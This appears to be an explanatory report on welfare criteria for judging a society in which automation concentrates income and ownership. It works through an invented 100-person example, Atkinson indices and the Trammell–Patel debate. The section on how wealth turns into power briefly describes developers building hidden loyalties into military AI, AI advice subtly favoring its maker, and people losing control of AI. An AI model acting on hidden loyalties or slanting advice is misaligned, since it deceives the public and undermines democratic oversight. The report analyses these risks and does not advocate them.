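# Welfare criteria for judging societies in which automation concentrates economic power

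## The kind of society in question, and what a welfare criterion is

A welfare criterion is a rule that ranks states of society as better or worse for the people in them. Economists use such rules to judge taxes, trade and new technology, and philosophers debate which rules should be used this way. The choice of rule matters less for most ordinary changes, because a change that makes people richer usually also makes them more secure and harder to ignore. Automation could break that link by producing a society in which nearly everyone is richer than today but the economy could run without nearly all of them. Different rules would rank such a society differently.

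In the society this report considers, machines do most of the producing, though a few people still work for pay. A narrow group owns the machines and collects almost all the income from them, while everyone else lives on state payments or small holdings, such as a few shares. According to Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, the extreme case is that labor becomes economically redundant, which happens once the machines that can replace it cost less than human subsistence. Nobody can then survive on a competitive wage, so income has to come from capital that people own or from benefits. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of productive assets, to approach 100 percent once robots and computers can produce without human workers. In developed countries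 it has historically been between 20 and 40 percent.

None of this has happened yet. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) call the economic effects of AI so far disappointing outside narrow applications such as coding and telemarketing. They treat full automation as a plausible scenario worth preparing for. We can ask how good such a society would be without first settling how likely it is.

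### Income, ownership, leverage and political power

Discussions of "inequality" in such a society tend to conflate four things. Income is what a person receives in a year. Ownership is title to the assets that produce income. Economic leverage is the ability to gain concessions because others need one's labor, purchases, taxes or cooperation. Political power is a say in what the law is and how the state uses force. A nurse in a present-day democracy has some of each because she earns a wage, owns assets through a pension fund, can strike, and can vote. If machines take over her work, she could lose some of these and keep others.

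Some proposed policies would spread income without spreading ownership. Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone a regular sum, while under universal basic capital it gives everyone a stake in productive assets. Growiec and colleagues expect either to reduce income inequality, provided that taxes on capital fund the basic income and that it rises along with capital income. But only basic capital makes the recipients owners. Trammell and Patel show that a flat tax on consumption, paid back to everyone in equal sums, would keep sharing out income, but that ownership would still become completely concentrated if large investors earned better returns than small ones.

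Concentrated ownership can also have little effect on income inequality. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which adds very little to it because carrots are such a small part of the economy. They think concentrated ownership of capital in general would be worrying even if capital's share of income were low, because political and military power would come with it.

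Leverage is the least familiar of the four. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which people now deliberately use economic power: they strike, boycott companies, buy products that match their values, seek work in some industries rather than others, and donate. Someone who lives on a transfer cannot strike. She can still boycott a shop, but the boycott will hurt only as much as her spending and her neighbors' spending matter to the shop. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the case in which people's share of economic influence shrinks while their absolute wealth holds steady or even grows, which could happen in an economy with excellent growth statistics.

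In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, fears that a few very rich people could in effect control government policy while "ordinary citizens have no influence because they lack economic leverage." He treats this as a problem separate from job loss and from inequality as such. Trammell and Patel think a democracy could keep power widely shared even after labor has become comparatively useless, though they would not count on this happening by default. Their disagreement with Amodei is about how societies work, and no welfare criterion can settle it.

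### An example society of 100 people

The following society is invented, and so are its figures, which are in thousands of dollars a year.

| State | Each of 99 people | The one owner | Total output | Share going to the 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 1,000 | 5,950 | 83% |
| After with transfers | 75 | 100,000 | 107,425 | 7% |
| After without transfers | 10 | 106,435 | 107,425 | 1% |

Before automation, the 99 live mostly on wages. In After with transfers, they have 50 percent more, none of it from wages. The two later states differ by a payment of 65 to each of the 99, a total of 6,435, or about 6 percent of what the owner would otherwise have. Output is the same in both, so the example assumes that taxing the owner wastes nothing and does not discourage production. This is optimistic, since Trammell and Patel expect taxes on capital to slow growth, and to slow it more in an automated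 economy than they do now.

Formal work contains a less extreme version of the pattern in the "After without transfers" case, which may look contrived because output rises eighteenfold while 99 people become poorer. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which automation raises capital, output, total consumption and even the total wage bill, yet low-skilled workers earn less from their work. Protecting the poor among these workers requires broader ownership, transfers, or another way of sharing the gains.

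The Gini coefficient is an index of inequality that is 0 when all incomes are equal and close to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.16 for Before, 0.92 for After with transfers and 0.98 for After without transfers. Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 before redistribution and give 0.63, for South Africa in 2014, as the highest income figure on record for any country. Their illustrative figure for a fully automated economy is 0.95. The Before state is unrealistically equal because 99 people have identical incomes, while the After states are roughly where Trammell and Patel expect an automated economy to end up. The index differs little between the two After states, even though the 99 are seven and a half times as rich with transfers as without, so a measure of inequality is not enough to judge how well people are doing.

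### What a criterion adds to the facts

Growiec and colleagues trace how each policy would change the distribution of income, but they decline to impose any social preference about how much inequality is acceptable. Their work therefore shows that certain transfers would narrow the income gap, but not whether After with transfers is a better society than Before. Korinek and Juelfs assume a utilitarian planner, who maximizes the sum of everyone's utility. They need this assumption, in addition to economic facts, to conclude that society should phase out work as machine income rises, starting with the people who produce least and like their jobs least.

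The least controversial criterion is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. In terms of income, the move from Before to After with transfers is a Pareto improvement, since the 99 gain 25 each and the owner gains 99,000. The move to After without transfers is not, since the 99 lose 40 each. The criterion does not rank the two later states against each other, because introducing the transfers costs the owner 6,435 and abolishing them costs everyone else 65 each. Someone who accepted only Pareto improvements could not say whether the transfers are a good thing once the machines are running. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) adds that clear Pareto improvements are very hard to find if one counts every single person, because almost any innovation ruins some competitor.

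Baujard (2013), in *Welfare economics*, distinguishes two schools that tried to get further. The British one, after Kaldor and Hicks, relied on the compensation test, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The American one, after Bergson and Samuelson, relied on a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's well-being or income into one measure of how well a society does. A simple version is

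W = g(y₁) + g(y₂) + … + g(y₁₀₀),

where each y is one person's income and g converts it into social value. If g is a straight line, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it, W simply tracks total output, and the two later states tie for first place. If g flattens as income rises, a dollar counts for more in a poor person's hands. Economists call this inequality aversion, and with enough of it After without transfers drops below Before. At the extreme, where only the worst-off person counts, the three states score 50, 75 and 10.

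Anyone who writes down such a formula has to make three choices, and most disputes about the automated society come from disagreement over one of them.

One choice is what counts as good for a person. Income is at best a stand-in. The Happier Lives Institute, in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), classes wealth as valuable only as a means to something else. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* reproduces the standard division of the alternatives, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. To judge the welfare of a machinist among the 99 who now receives 75 for doing nothing, a hedonist would ask how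 her days feel, and a desire theorist would ask whether she wanted the job more than the money. Someone with an objective list might include accomplishment on it and count a loss even if she is content.

Another choice is how to combine different people's welfare. Fleurbaey's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* sets out the main positions. Egalitarians care about relative standing, and the owner's income rises from 20 times everyone else's in Before to about 1,333 times in After with transfers. Parfit's priority view gives extra weight to badly off people because they are badly off, regardless of their distance from the top. On Harry Frankfurt's sufficiency view, only people below some threshold have a claim to priority. Both Before and After with transfers are satisfactory if the threshold is 40, but Before fails for 99 people out of 100 if it is 60.

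Fleurbaey also separates two reasons for bending the curve g, which can lead two economists to write the same formula and mean different things by it. A utilitarian with no objection to unequal utilities will still bend the curve if an extra thousand dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one, which is a claim about people. A believer in the priority view will bend it further on ethical grounds, after measuring well-being itself.

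The remaining choice is what period to assess and how to treat risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains that well-being can be assessed at a moment or over a whole life. Some philosophers hold that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total well-being. On their view, the machinist who lost her trade at fifty may be worse off than a neighbor's child who never had one.

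Risk matters too, because a judge can evaluate a society from before or after people know their places in it. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine perfect insurance markets that open before people know whether they will be workers or innovators. People would insure against losing their wages, and the winners would later pay the losers under those contracts. Someone who does not yet know which of the 100 places she will occupy faces the same average income, about 1,074, in both later states. Without transfers, though, she has a 99% chance of getting 10 and a 1% chance of getting 106,435. Most people would pay a good deal to avoid that lottery. Korinek and Stiglitz infer that, from this earlier standpoint, compensating workers is a matter of efficiency rather than redistribution.

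A comparison of single years also leaves out the risk that the payments stop. Suppose the 99 fall back to an income of 10 whenever that happens. A person who cares only about average income should prefer After with transfers to Before only if the chance of payment in a given year is above roughly 62 percent, and a cautious person would want a higher chance.

### Five families of criteria

Different answers to these questions have produced five broad families.

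- Criteria of income and consumption rank societies by what people can buy, with more or less extra weight on the poor.
- Criteria of felt well-being rest on people's own reports of their life satisfaction, moods and sense of purpose.
- Capability criteria concern real opportunities to do or be something one has reason to value, including opportunities that a person never takes up.
- Criteria of freedom from unchecked power count it as a harm in itself to be subject to another's power to interfere at will (philosophers call this domination), even if the powerful person is kind and never interferes.
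- Criteria of influence over the future turn on whether people can still direct where their society goes; Kulveit and colleagues regard losing that ability as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls below its current level.

After with transfers does better than Before on income. It looks bad on unchecked power and influence over the future, unless some institution restrains the owner. How well it does on felt well-being depends heavily on whether people adapt, and "adapt" has two meanings.

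Hedonic adaptation is the return of reported well-being toward its earlier level after circumstances change. A woman gets a large raise, is delighted for some months, and a year later rates her life about as she did before. She would still be angry if her employer took the raise back. An adaptive preference is a want that has weakened or changed to fit what a person can get. A man hopes for years to buy a house, prices rise beyond what he can afford, and eventually he says he never much wanted one. He might now turn down a house if someone offered it to him.

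The woman's feeling has faded but she still wants the same thing, whereas the man's want has changed. If the 99 are as cheerful five years after losing their jobs as they were before, a survey of life satisfaction will show no lasting loss, even if they badly want the jobs back. If they have also stopped wanting jobs, or a say in how things are run, a desire theorist will find no loss either, and only criteria that rest on neither feelings nor wants will still count one. Not every changed want is suspect. Amodei hopes that people will learn to separate their sense of worth from the economic value they produce, and plenty of contented retirees have done so. But an observer can find it hard to distinguish that change of mind from the man's change of mind about the house.

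## How automation could take income, ownership and influence from most people

The example of 100 people assumes that one owner ends up with nearly all the output. In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel try to show how a real economy could reach that point. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that rich people save more than poor people and earn better returns, so wealth becomes ever more concentrated until a large war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Many economists replied that Piketty was wrong about the past. Trammell and Patel agree, but they expect automation to make him right about the future.

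### Why more machines have meant higher wages

A workshop with ten carpenters gains much more from its first ten hammers than from its fiftieth. Similarly, as the owners of capital accumulate more of it, each unit earns them less, while workers, now scarcer relative to capital, can charge more. If the return on capital falls fast enough, capital's share of national income shrinks even as the amount of capital grows. Economists call capital and labor gross complements in this case, and gross substitutes when accumulating capital raises its share of income.

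The dividing line is a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how far firms change their ratio of machines to workers, in percent, when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. In the standard model with a constant σ,

capital income ÷ labor income = c × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where K is the quantity of capital, L the quantity of labor and c a constant. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so more capital per worker means a smaller share for capital. When σ is above 1, the share grows. The table below starts from an economy in which a third of income goes to capital and multiplies the machines per worker by 100, with everything else fixed.

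| Elasticity σ | Output | Wage | Labor share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 99.5% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 16 times | 4 times | 17% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 times | unchanged | 2% |

In the middle row, workers earn four times as much as before but have lost three quarters of their share, so their disempowerment is purely relative. The wage does not fall in any row, and accumulation alone cannot push the 99 down to an income of 10. That would require a machine that does a worker's whole job for less than the worker used to earn, because no employer would then pay a worker more than the machine costs.

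There is strong evidence, at least for the United States, that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) has been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies. They add that, among countries at the technological frontier, capital's share of income tends to be smaller in those with more capital per worker. Inventors also mostly try to save labor, which suggests that labor is the bottleneck.

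If robots could operate the machines that people operate now, adding machines would no longer require adding workers. The return on each new machine would then hold up as machines multiplied, and capital's share of income would climb toward 100 percent. But this happens only if human labor stops being a bottleneck entirely. If AI makes most things cheap but some important goods still need human workers, spending can shift toward those goods, and labor's share could even rise.

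### Why ownership would keep concentrating

If income came only from capital, the distribution of income would follow the distribution of wealth. The Gini coefficient for American wealth is 0.75, compared with 0.42 for income. So if everyone's wealth consisted of shares in one fund, full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75.

Trammell and Patel think it would go higher, because poorer people own the wrong assets. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, typically their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help make robots or energy. Company shares would gain much more value. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of American households held 54 percent of publicly traded stock, and the bottom half held 1 percent. Trammell and Patel estimate from such totals that the Gini coefficient for stock ownership is probably well above 0.9. AI startups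 have even fewer owners. They base their illustrative Gini coefficient of 0.95 for income after full automation on this reasoning.

That figure also assumes that everyone saves at the same rate, earns the same return, pays the same tax rate and suffers no shocks. The gap keeps widening if the owner saves at a higher rate or earns a higher return. If the owner's fortune grows by 8 percent a year and a neighbor's savings grow by 5 percent, the ratio between them doubles about every 25 years and rises seventeenfold in a century. Or suppose both earn 30 percent, which is possible in an economy of self-replicating factories, and the owner reinvests everything while the neighbor reinvests half. The ratio then doubles in less than six years.

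Large investors earn higher returns than small savers partly because investing has fixed costs. A large fund can afford to pay people to examine a private company whose value lies in secret technology, but a small saver cannot. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now, which puts more of the growth out of small savers' reach. AI might reverse this trend by making such firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool, though Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap in returns would close entirely.

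These problems already exist, but full automation would stop the usual corrections from working. At present, returns on capital fall as it accumulates, young people save from their wages, and founders without inherited money sometimes overtake the old rich. Full automation would remove the first two corrections, and also the third once AI systems start companies in place of human founders. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine underused workers with imported equipment. Heirs could still squander fortunes, but trusts that forbid them to spend the principal already make this harder.

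Inequality can grow even when automation is far from complete. In the *Uneven Growth* model, automation raises the return on wealth, which increases inequality between people with more wealth and people with less. The same process makes wages, and therefore incomes at the bottom, more likely to stagnate.

### Whether the sellers of AI would take the gains

A company that sells AI might do far better than other owners of capital. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, describes how this could happen. The first developer to automate AI research could use each system to build the next one and pull far ahead. It could then hold a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps only for a time, and earn trillions of dollars a year. Companies already use some models without releasing them to the public.

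There is some reason to doubt that AI developers would keep most of the gains. Trammell and Patel note that developers of new technologies have usually captured a minority of the profits, and that most of the gains from railroads went to people who bought and shipped goods rather than to the owners of the lines. 80,000 Hours also grants that the feedback from AI research might die out, which would let competitors catch up. If competition drove down the price of AI, the gains would go to its customers and to whoever owned the things AI needs, such as energy and sites for data centers. Most people could still lose their share without a monopoly, although a monopoly would make the concentration more extreme.

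### Why labor's share might stop well short of zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that machines may come to replace workers easily and that capital's share of income may rise a lot. But he argues that the share would approach 100 percent only if machines became perfect substitutes for workers, leaving no task in which people have a comparative advantage, or if capital grew without limit.

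Capital grows without limit only if savers always find the next machine worth paying for. Albrecht supposes that they want 3 to 5 percent a year for postponing consumption. They must also recover what the machine loses in value. For cutting-edge AI hardware, he thinks a loss of 30 percent a year is plausible, mostly because newer models make it obsolete. The next machine would then have to earn at least 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, capital stops accumulating, perhaps when its share of income is 70 or 80 percent. Fast progress helps machines replace people, but it also makes existing machines lose their value sooner, which raises the return that savers need.

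The point about obsolescence seems weaker than the rest. Old hardware loses value because new hardware does more for the same money, which also gives investors a reason to keep buying. But Albrecht is right that a rise in capital's share is very different from a rise to 100 percent. Land, energy or a set of tasks that still need people could keep the share below that. If output were as high as in the two After states and labor kept a quarter of it, each of the 99 would earn about 271, more than five times their income in Before. They could also disrupt production by going on strike.

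### Whether taxing capital would help

Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive and preferably global tax on capital. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying it. If savers insist on a 5 percent return after tax and the government takes half of all capital income, a machine must earn 10 percent before tax to attract funding. Fewer machines earn that much, so workers have less equipment, and wages fall until savers again get their 5 percent. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

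While most people still live on wages, taxing to fund transfers may not raise workers' consumption. In the long run of a model like Albrecht's, workers lose at least as much in wages as the tax raises, so giving them all the revenue would leave them no better off. This weakens the blogger Zvi's objection in *Dos Capital* that redistribution can obviously reduce inequality and that transfers can also raise workers' consumption.

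His result does not carry over to the fully automated economy. It requires an economy that has reached a steady state, where savers earn just enough to make saving worthwhile. In the economy that Trammell and Patel describe, returns stay above that level forever, so a tax can take part of the excess and slow accumulation without stopping it. Few wages would remain for the tax to reduce. Even if the tax destroyed a fifth of all output in the example society, the owner would still have about 78,500 after transfers had raised each of the 99 to 75.

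Governments could also tax land and other natural resources, which nobody can move abroad or decline to produce. Trammell and Patel put the resource share of world income at about 5 percent and point out that such a tax could not raise more than that, so it would do little about inequality. It could still reduce poverty considerably. Five percent of the example society's output would pay each of the 99 about 54. Added to the 10 they have in After without transfers, this would leave them better off than in Before. A later section considers whether anyone would keep collecting such a tax for them.

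### Whether people will still want human work

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, expects paid work to survive because people want things from other people. In 1810, 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later, 1 percent did, and nobody could have described the new jobs in advance. His example is podcasting, from which both he and Patel earn money. He expects audiences to keep preferring human hosts, lovers to prefer human lovers, and buyers to value art more when they know a person made it. He also thinks Trammell and Patel are selective about human nature, because they assume that people will keep envying the rich but not that people will keep wanting each other's company and work.

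Trammell and Patel have an answer to part of this. Full automation in their sense does not require every job to disappear. It requires only that each human service have a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers do not shift their spending to the human version as the machine version gets cheap. Concerts by human pianists could continue forever and still make up a tiny part of the economy. Zvi reproduces a remark by Patel on the same lines: "I don't see why sports and restaurants would bottleneck the Dyson sphere though." (A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around a star.)

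The outcome therefore depends on what fraction of their income people would spend on human work, and that fraction need not be large. If everyone in After with transfers spent a tenth of their income on services from the 99, the 99 would earn about 109 each, more than double what they had in Before. But more than nine tenths of that money would come from the owner. If the owner preferred to use machines or reinvest, the 99 would have only each other as customers and would earn about 7.5 each. Compounding makes this a bigger problem for Thompson's argument, because over time it leaves the most wealth with the people who spend the smallest share of it.

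Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything yet stays under human control and the property law of 2025. He thinks people are more likely to lose control of such AI altogether, and if they did reach abundance, he would expect ideas about ownership to change. Zvi shares this doubt and lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel make, including that humans will remain the main holders of capital and that courts will respect claims of any size. If AI systems could own property and invested better than people, they would end up with nearly all of it, and which humans owned the most would hardly matter.

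These are serious objections to Trammell and Patel's account as a prediction. But they are less reassuring for the 99 than they may seem, because a society that stopped respecting the owner's title to the machines might also stop respecting a pension, a small shareholding or a legal right to a monthly payment.

### How wealth could turn into power

Zvi says he would be content to be very rich while other people owned galaxies, provided that politics stayed stable. He acknowledges one good counterargument, that enough wealth soon becomes power. 80,000 Hours describes three ways AI could concentrate power, meaning economic, political or military control, in a very small group.

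One way automation could reduce most people's influence is by changing who funds the government. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, officials would have more reason to please those companies. Elections might continue but decide little, because the economy could change so much between them. In a more extreme version, one company or country grows faster than everyone else for so long that it owns most of the world's wealth.

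Another route is damage to the public's understanding of what is going on. Developers have reasons to keep their best systems secret. Citizens who rely on AI for advice may get answers that subtly favor the company that built it, whether or not anyone intended this. A rich lobbyist could run a separate persuasion campaign aimed at each legislator. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied route and doubts that it would be enough on its own.

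Finally, someone could use automation to seize power outright. Large undertakings have always needed many people who could refuse to take part. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 at its peak. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated weapons trained to obey one official would fire. A developer might also build hidden loyalties into systems it sells to an army, or a foreign power might hack them. However, 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and that whoever captured one government would still be far from controlling everything.

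The routes reinforce one another. Money buys influence over institutions, control of institutions brings in money and control of information, and a misinformed public cannot organize against either. But most people who are powerful today would lose out if a tiny group took over, so voters, journalists and most of the rich share a reason to resist.

Several of these changes could come long before machines do all the work.

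| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Automation raises inequality through returns on wealth | Some automation |
| Capital's share rises as machines accumulate | Machines and workers that are easy to substitute |
| Labor's share falls to almost nothing | Machines that can replace people nearly everywhere, and returns that stay high forever |
| One developer gains a lasting lead | Automated AI research |
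| Governments stop depending on citizens' taxes | Automation broad enough for AI companies to pay most of the tax |
| Biased advice and lobbying mislead the public | Wide reliance on AI for information |
| A small group takes a state by force | Automated military systems |
| Strikes have no effect | Full automation |

People could therefore lose influence before they lose income. A country where most adults still earned good wages could be vulnerable to an automated coup, and measuring labor's share of income would not reveal that vulnerability.

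### Where things stood in late 2026

Labor's share of American income is at a record low. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 percent of output in the nonfarm business sector, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, and the series goes back to 1947 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). A broader Commerce Department measure put pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). The two measures cover different things, so the difference between them does not show a three-point fall in one quarter.

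Not all of the income share that workers lost went to the rich. M. Ray Perryman, who heads a consulting firm, explains in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* that nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income goes to replacing worn-out equipment and about 10 cents to taxes. After adjusting for both, he finds that profits, interest and rents rose from about 17 percent of net income in 2000 to 22.6 percent recently. Hourly pay rose 3.7 percent over the past year, less than inflation.

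AI cannot explain most of the decline in workers' share of GDP, which began decades ago. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) dates the peak to about 1970 and lists falling union membership, globalization, corporate mergers and tax policy among the developments that accompanied the fall. The economist Paul Krugman expects AI to speed up the decline. Spending on data centers, which employ very few people, is crowding out housing construction and manufacturing, and he thinks this will slow wage growth or possibly lower real wages, but probably not cause mass unemployment. He also argues that a falling labor share pushes the country further toward oligarchy, because a small class of extremely wealthy people owns so much of the capital and receives the income from it.

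Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who on balance expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies expected to cut routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones expected to add technical jobs. Most firms made only limited use of AI, often through subscriptions, and the typical firm had added little capital per worker.

The society this report considers does not exist. In the imagined society After with transfers, wages supply none of the 99's income, while in the United States pay and benefits still make up about half of all income. The United States is much closer to the imagined society in ownership, because American stockholdings are already almost as unequal as Trammell and Patel expect incomes to become.

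## Judging by income and consumption

In the "After with transfers" scenario, 99 people own almost no productive assets, yet each can buy 50% more than before. Ben Thompson asks in Stratechery whether it matters who owns the robots once people have every material thing they want. He reasons that if AI can do every job, then robots can do every job for everyone, and everyone can have food, clothing and any service they can imagine.

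It is too quick to assume that people would get what machines could make. Machines produce the same amount in After without transfers as in After with transfers, but without transfers the 99 live on 10 each. Thompson's question is still hard to answer for After with transfers, where the 99 can buy more of everything. Anyone who thinks they are worse off there has to explain what they have lost.

### The case for counting what people can buy

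Income and consumption have a practical advantage over other standards because statisticians already measure them. Tax records and household surveys make it possible to compare income and consumption across countries and decades. Nobody has an equally settled way to measure how far one person is at another's mercy, or how much say people have over the future.

Income also leaves people free to decide what is good for them. One of the 99 might spend her transfer on piano lessons, and her neighbor might buy a boat. A government that offered them "meaningful activity" instead would have to decide what counts as meaningful, and it would get this wrong for many people.

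The strongest argument for judging by income and consumption is probably that being poor is bad and being less poor is better. Each of the 99 would lose a third of their income if society went from After with transfers back to Before. A family that used to put off dental work to pay the rent would have to do so again, and a critic who prefers Before is asking them to accept this for the sake of goods they may not rank as highly as the critic does.

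Income has also been a good guide to other things people value. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, found a correlation of 0.98 across countries between output per person and a broader measure that includes leisure, life expectancy and inequality. But their data come from economies in which most people lived on wages, and the correlation might not hold in a fully automated economy.

### Output per person, compensation and the median

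Output per person rises about 18-fold, from 59.5 in Before to 1,074 in both later states. This measure alone cannot distinguish paying the 99 from leaving them on 10.

Kaldor and Hicks designed the compensation test to avoid weighing one person's gain against another's loss. According to Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, economists sometimes call it the potential Pareto improvement test. The move from Before to After without transfers passes easily, because the owner gains 105,435 and the 99 lose 3,960 between them. He could repay their losses 26 times over, and the test doesn't require him to actually do so.

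Once the machines are running, the test counts against actually compensating the 99. The transfers give the 99 exactly the amount taken from the owner, which is a tie. If collecting the tax wasted even one dollar, the 99 could no longer repay the owner in full, and the transfers would fail the test. The machines themselves pass because the owner could compensate the 99, even if he never does.

The test can also contradict itself. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that it can recommend moving from one state to another and then recommend moving back. *Scitovsky reversals and practical benefit-cost analysis* discusses this problem. Suppose a worker has two plots of land and an owner has one robot, and automation leaves the worker with one plot and the owner with two robots. Both would rather have one plot and one robot than two of either. The change passes the test because the owner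 could give the worker a robot. The worker would prefer the plot and robot to the original two plots, and the owner would still have one robot, as before. But reversing the change also passes, because the worker could then give the owner a plot. The owner would prefer the plot and robot to two robots, and the worker would still have one plot, as before the reversal. This cannot happen in the 100-person example, where money is the only good, but it could happen in a real automated economy, which would make some goods plentiful while land stayed scarce.

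Lozada (2021) shows that a move to a larger economy passes Kaldor's version of the test even if it makes everyone worse off, because the test depends on how well people could do if they shared out the larger stock of goods differently.

Over many changes, nearly everyone can come out ahead in the long run if the people who lose from one change gain from others. Defenders of the test can reasonably make this argument about building roads or lowering tariffs, where different people lose each time. But if machines replace labor across the whole economy, the same 99 people lose from every step because they never own the machines.

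Median consumption, the amount the person in the middle consumes, avoids these problems. If everyone spends what they receive, it rises from 50 to 75 with transfers and falls to 10 without them, and changes in the owner's consumption don't affect it. But it can also miss changes in what the poor consume. For the same total cost, a government could give 51 of the 99 about 145 each and the other 48 nothing, and the median would nearly double.

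Measuring consumption also understates how unusual the owner is. If he reinvests 99 percent of his income in After with transfers, he consumes 1,000, about 13 times as much as each of the others. In Before, he consumed 20 times as much as each of the others if he spent all his income. By this measure, society has become more equal, although he now owns nearly everything.

### Atkinson's measure

A better measure would count everyone, and count the poor for more. Anthony Atkinson proposed the standard one in 1970. As *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains, he imagined an independent judge with explicit values and asked what income, if everyone received it, the judge would consider as good as the actual distribution. This is the equally distributed equivalent income. For n people with incomes y₁ to yₙ,

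equivalent income = [(y₁^(1−ε) + y₂^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) ÷ n]^(1/(1−ε)),

where ε is the degree of inequality aversion. At ε = 0 the equivalent income is the ordinary average. At ε = 1 the formula breaks down as written, but as ε approaches 1 it approaches the geometric mean, which comes from multiplying all n incomes together and taking the nth root.

If one person has k times another's income, an extra dollar counts k^ε times as much for the poorer one. In After without transfers, the owner has about 10,600 times as much income as anyone else. An extra dollar for one of the 99 counts about 10,600 times as much as one for the owner if ε is 1, and about 103 times as much if ε is 0.5.

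| Inequality aversion (ε) | Before | After with transfers | After without transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 59.5 | 1,074 | 1,074 |
| 0.5 | 53.5 | 137.7 | 40.9 |
| 1 | 51.5 | 80.6 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 10.1 |
| Infinite (only the worst off count) | 50 | 75 | 10 |

"After without transfers" ranks above "Before" until ε reaches about 0.46, which is close to values people use in practice. For example, the worked example in R-bloggers' *What is the Atkinson index?* (2021) uses a default of 0.5. A judge with an ε of 0.4, who still gives considerable extra weight to the poor, would conclude that the owner's gain outweighs the ruin of 99 people. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, found the same sensitivity in international data, where the ranking of countries depended heavily on his choice of ε.

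After with transfers beats Before in every row.

### Why a rise for everyone always passes

That result holds for every ε because the move from Before to After with transfers raises everyone's income. Atkinson's equivalent income rises whenever all incomes rise, as does any other measure that increases in each person's own income. Greater inequality aversion can shrink the value of the owner's gain to almost nothing, but it cannot make it negative, and the other 99 people still gain.

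This holds even for measures that seem to penalize inequality heavily. One popular adjustment multiplies average income by one minus the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.16 to 0.92 in After with transfers, so the adjustment removes more than nine tenths of average income there. Adjusted income still rises from about 50 to about 85.

So caring more about the poor cannot justify the view that After with transfers is worse than Before. Someone who holds that view has to compare people with one another, count goods other than income, or consider the risk that the 75 stops coming.

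A criterion that compares people with one another counts the owner's wealth against the society, whether or not it hurts anyone. Suppose a fire destroyed nine tenths of the owner's income and left the transfers intact. Someone who objects to inequality as such has to say that the fire improved the society in at least one respect, although it helped nobody. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection, and many find it decisive. It has less force if the owner's wealth makes the 99 unhappy or gives him power over them, but then the complaint is about unhappiness or power rather than inequality itself.

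Income alone also supports a weaker criticism of After with transfers, that the society is better than Before but much worse than it could be. Atkinson's index of inequality is one minus the ratio of equivalent income to average income, and with ε at 1 it is 0.92. The society could therefore be just as well off with about 7.5 percent of its output if people shared it equally. If equal sharing did not discourage production, sharing all of the output would give everyone 1,074. Even the owner would then have slightly more than the 1,000 he had in Before.

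### Priority and sufficiency

The priority view, which seems the moral theory most likely to support an objection on behalf of the 99, gives them extra weight based on how little they have, not on how much more the owner has. Someone who holds this view will want larger transfers, perhaps urgently, but has no reason to prefer a society in which the 99 have 50.

A sufficiency threshold leads to the same verdict if it stays fixed. If people need 100 to have enough, all 99 fall short in all three states, so the states have to be compared by combined shortfall rather than by the number of people below the line. That shortfall is 4,950 in Before, 2,475 in After with transfers and 8,910 in After without transfers.

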